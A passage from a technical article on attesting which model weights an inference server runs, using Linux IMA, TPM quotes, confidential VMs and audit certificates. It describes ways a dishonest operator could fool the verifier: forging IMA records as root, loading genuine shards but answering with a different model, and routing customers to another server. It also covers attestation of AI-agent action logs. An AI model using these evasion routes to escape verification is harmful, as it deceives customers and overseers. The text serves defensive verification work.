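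According to Intel's article, the kernel code may never become part of mainline Linux, and the later plan is to use a virtual TPM because it needs no kernel changes. In June 2025, Gong's *IMA Root of Trust (RoT) Framework* proposed a general layer that would let IMA use a TPM, TDX or Huawei's VirtCCA. Bottomley (2025) objected in the same discussion that this duplicated an existing kernel interface for confidential machines. Linux 6.16 publishes the TDX registers through that interface, according to a pull request on the Linux kernel mailing list (2025), but this doesn't make IMA use them. An operator who wants to keep a standard kernel should choose the virtual TPM.

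Neither anchor protects the disk, which the host still controls. *Subverting Linux’ Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Bohling, Mueller et al., 2020) showed that untrusted storage can undermine IMA's hashes. The remedy is to check every block as the kernel reads it, with fs-verity or dm-verity, or to use authenticated disk encryption.

Physical access is another weakness. Imamura cites recent work in which researchers extracted the signing keys of current confidential computing platforms using equipment that cost less than a thousand dollars. Someone with such a key can forge the processor's reports. Imamura recommends that a neutral party, such as a large cloud provider, host machines whose reports others rely on. The same recommendation applies to a model server whose operator might profit from running a cheaper model.

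### From a matching record to the model that answers

If the kernel is genuine, a record that matches the publisher's digest for shard 1 supports the conclusion that a process opened a file with exactly that shard's contents between the last boot and the quote, in a way that matched the policy.

A verifier who concludes from a record that a process opened a file is assuming that nobody has misused root. Any program with access to the TPM device can extend PCR 10, and root has that access. An intruder with root could invent a record for a genuine shard, extend the register with its template digest, and insert the record into the list before sending it. The replay would succeed even though no process had opened the shard. But the intruder couldn't remove the record of an altered shard. The list is therefore stronger evidence that the machine opened no unexpected files covered by the policy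 than that it opened the expected ones. Because root can forge records, a verifier has reason to insist on recognizing every record, including those for programs that root starts.

**Did the server read the file?** An `ima-ng` record doesn't distinguish the model server from a backup job. Other templates can add the file's owner, group and permissions, but not the process that opened it. The operator can work around this with a separate register. This rule goes directly before the worked policy's line for the model filesystem:

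```
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=8bcbe394-4f13-4144-be8e-5aa9ea2ce2f6 uid=990 pcr=13
```

Reads by user 990 now produce records for PCR 13, and other users' reads produce records for PCR 10. The kernel checks for duplicates separately for each register, so a backup's reads can't keep the server's reads from being recorded. It should also reuse a shard digest it has already calculated. According to the IMA documentation, there is still only one list, and the verifier replays it in the same way, with both registers in the quote. PCR 13 must be free, which it isn't on some machines with systemd. Root can still run a program as user 990. The commands in earlier sections that open the shards in advance also run as user 990, but should run as another user here.

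The records also don't show whether a server used the files it opened. It could open 30 genuine shards, discard them and answer with a smaller model that it got over the network. The verifier has to rule this out from the server's code. If the verifier recognises the digests of an unmodified vLLM release, knows its command-line options, and knows that the interfaces for replacing weights are off, the shards the server opened are very probably the ones it loaded.

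The list records the files measured since boot, so if a server has loaded two models, a verifier can't tell from the list which one is now answering. The simplest remedy is to load only one model per boot. In a cloud, an operator can create a new virtual machine for each model version, so that the list contains only one model's set of 40 files.

The customer must also know that the answer came from the machine that produced the quote. An operator could forward the verifier's requests to a server with the expected files and the customer's questions to a different one. To prevent this, the server can generate the key pair for customer connections inside the attested machine and include a hash of the public key in the quote. The customer then knows which machine is at the other end, as long as the private key never leaves that machine.

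Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, applies a similar idea to individual outputs. An operator could produce signed logs of an AI agent's actions just as easily with a different model. Sokolov's protocol puts a hash of the agent's output and the verifier's random number into the TPM's signed quote. In a small experiment with a software TPM, PCR 3 held a digest that stood for the model. The verifier accepted the correct state, reported "Contested" after Sokolov changed the digest, and reported "Expired" for an old quote. It also rejected a forged output that came with a genuine quote.

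The experiment didn't hash a model. Sokolov writes that attesting a particular model version requires measuring the model into the attested state, which "not all deployments" do today, and names IMA as an existing way to do it. The worked policy would add this measurement. A real server should use a register other than PCR 3, though, because extending a boot register later makes `boot_aggregate` fail to match the quote. Even with a real TPM, the quote would tie the output to the machine's state without proving that the model computed it, because a dishonest server could submit any text for signing.

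IMA wouldn't detect changes made to the weights in main memory after it measured the file. A confidential virtual machine keeps the host from making such changes, and a GPU with its own confidential mode extends this protection to the GPU. Neither helps if an intruder takes over the server process from inside the virtual machine, but frequent server restarts limit how long the intruder's changes to memory can last.

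The verifier can also test the model directly by sending it prompts and comparing the answers with those of its own copy. This covers all three questions, but only for the prompts the verifier tries. Identical copies can still give different answers. Sokolov points out that random sampling prevents exact repetition unless the verifier knows the random number generator's state, and that parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order and get slightly different results.

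### Servers that hash their own weights

The server can identify the weights it uses better than the kernel can. In one of the examples in *Attestable Audit*, a company wants to prove something about a secret model without sharing the weights. It runs the model behind an open-source server in a confidential virtual machine. The processor's report and IMA's list identify the server's code, which the verifier can read. The server hashes the weights it has loaded and adds the digest to the evidence, for example in a field of the processor's report that software can fill. Imamura argues that the verifier can trust the digest because it has verified the code that calculates it.

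A customer can't tell from a digest alone how a secret model behaves, so the company also needs an audit certificate. To get one, the company runs a public test program on the weights in another confidential machine, which signs the digest together with the results. A customer who finds the same digest in the server's evidence knows that the server's model got those results, such as a score for resisting prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input). The company can run many tests and show only the good results, so Imamura advises customers to specify the tests they require.

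Imamura built a prototype only for a much simpler case, the analysis of a Python script in an Intel SGX enclave, so the language-model version is still a design. The certificates don't depend on server-side hashing. In another of Imamura's examples, the file hash in an IMA record plays the same role for a script, and it could do so for a weight shard on a local disk if the certificate and IMA use the same hash algorithm.

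| | IMA records | Digests from the server |
|---|---|---|
| Code the verifier has to trust for the digest | The kernel and what started it | The same, plus the server |
| Works with an unmodified server | Yes | No |
| Includes weights streamed over the network | No | Yes |
| Includes files nobody mentioned | Yes, if the policy covers them | Only if the server's code does |
| Identifies the model in use now | Only with one model per boot | Yes |

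The strongest argument for IMA is that it doesn't rely on the inference server. A new vLLM release, a closed-source server or a careless plugin can't prevent the kernel from hashing a shard on the model disk. If the server did the hashing, someone would have to review the relevant code again at every release, and the server imports thousands of Python files.

Server-side hashing is the better choice when there are no weight files, or when the server changes its weights without a restart. The server can also hash the same bytes it sends to the GPU, which removes the gap between the check and the later read. With eight GPUs, a worker that reads only its own part of each array can't calculate the digest of the whole shard. The server would need to hash each array or part separately, and the verifier would need new reference values to match.

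The server also needs a safe place for its digest. On TDX, a program can extend an RTMR by writing to a file. The Linux kernel mailing list's *tsm* (2025) proposes this interface for uses such as recording a container image before it runs. Another privileged program on the same machine could write a false digest to that file, so the verifier still needs IMA's list of programs, which Imamura's design includes.

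For the example server, which loads a public model from a local disk, IMA with fs-verity and one model per boot is probably enough, and requires no changes to vLLM. A service that streams its weights or replaces them every hour should add hashing to the server and use IMA mainly to measure the server's code. If the server and IMA both produce a digest for the same shard, the digests should match. If they don't, either the server loaded something other than the file the kernel hashed, or there is a bug in the server's hashing or in IMA.
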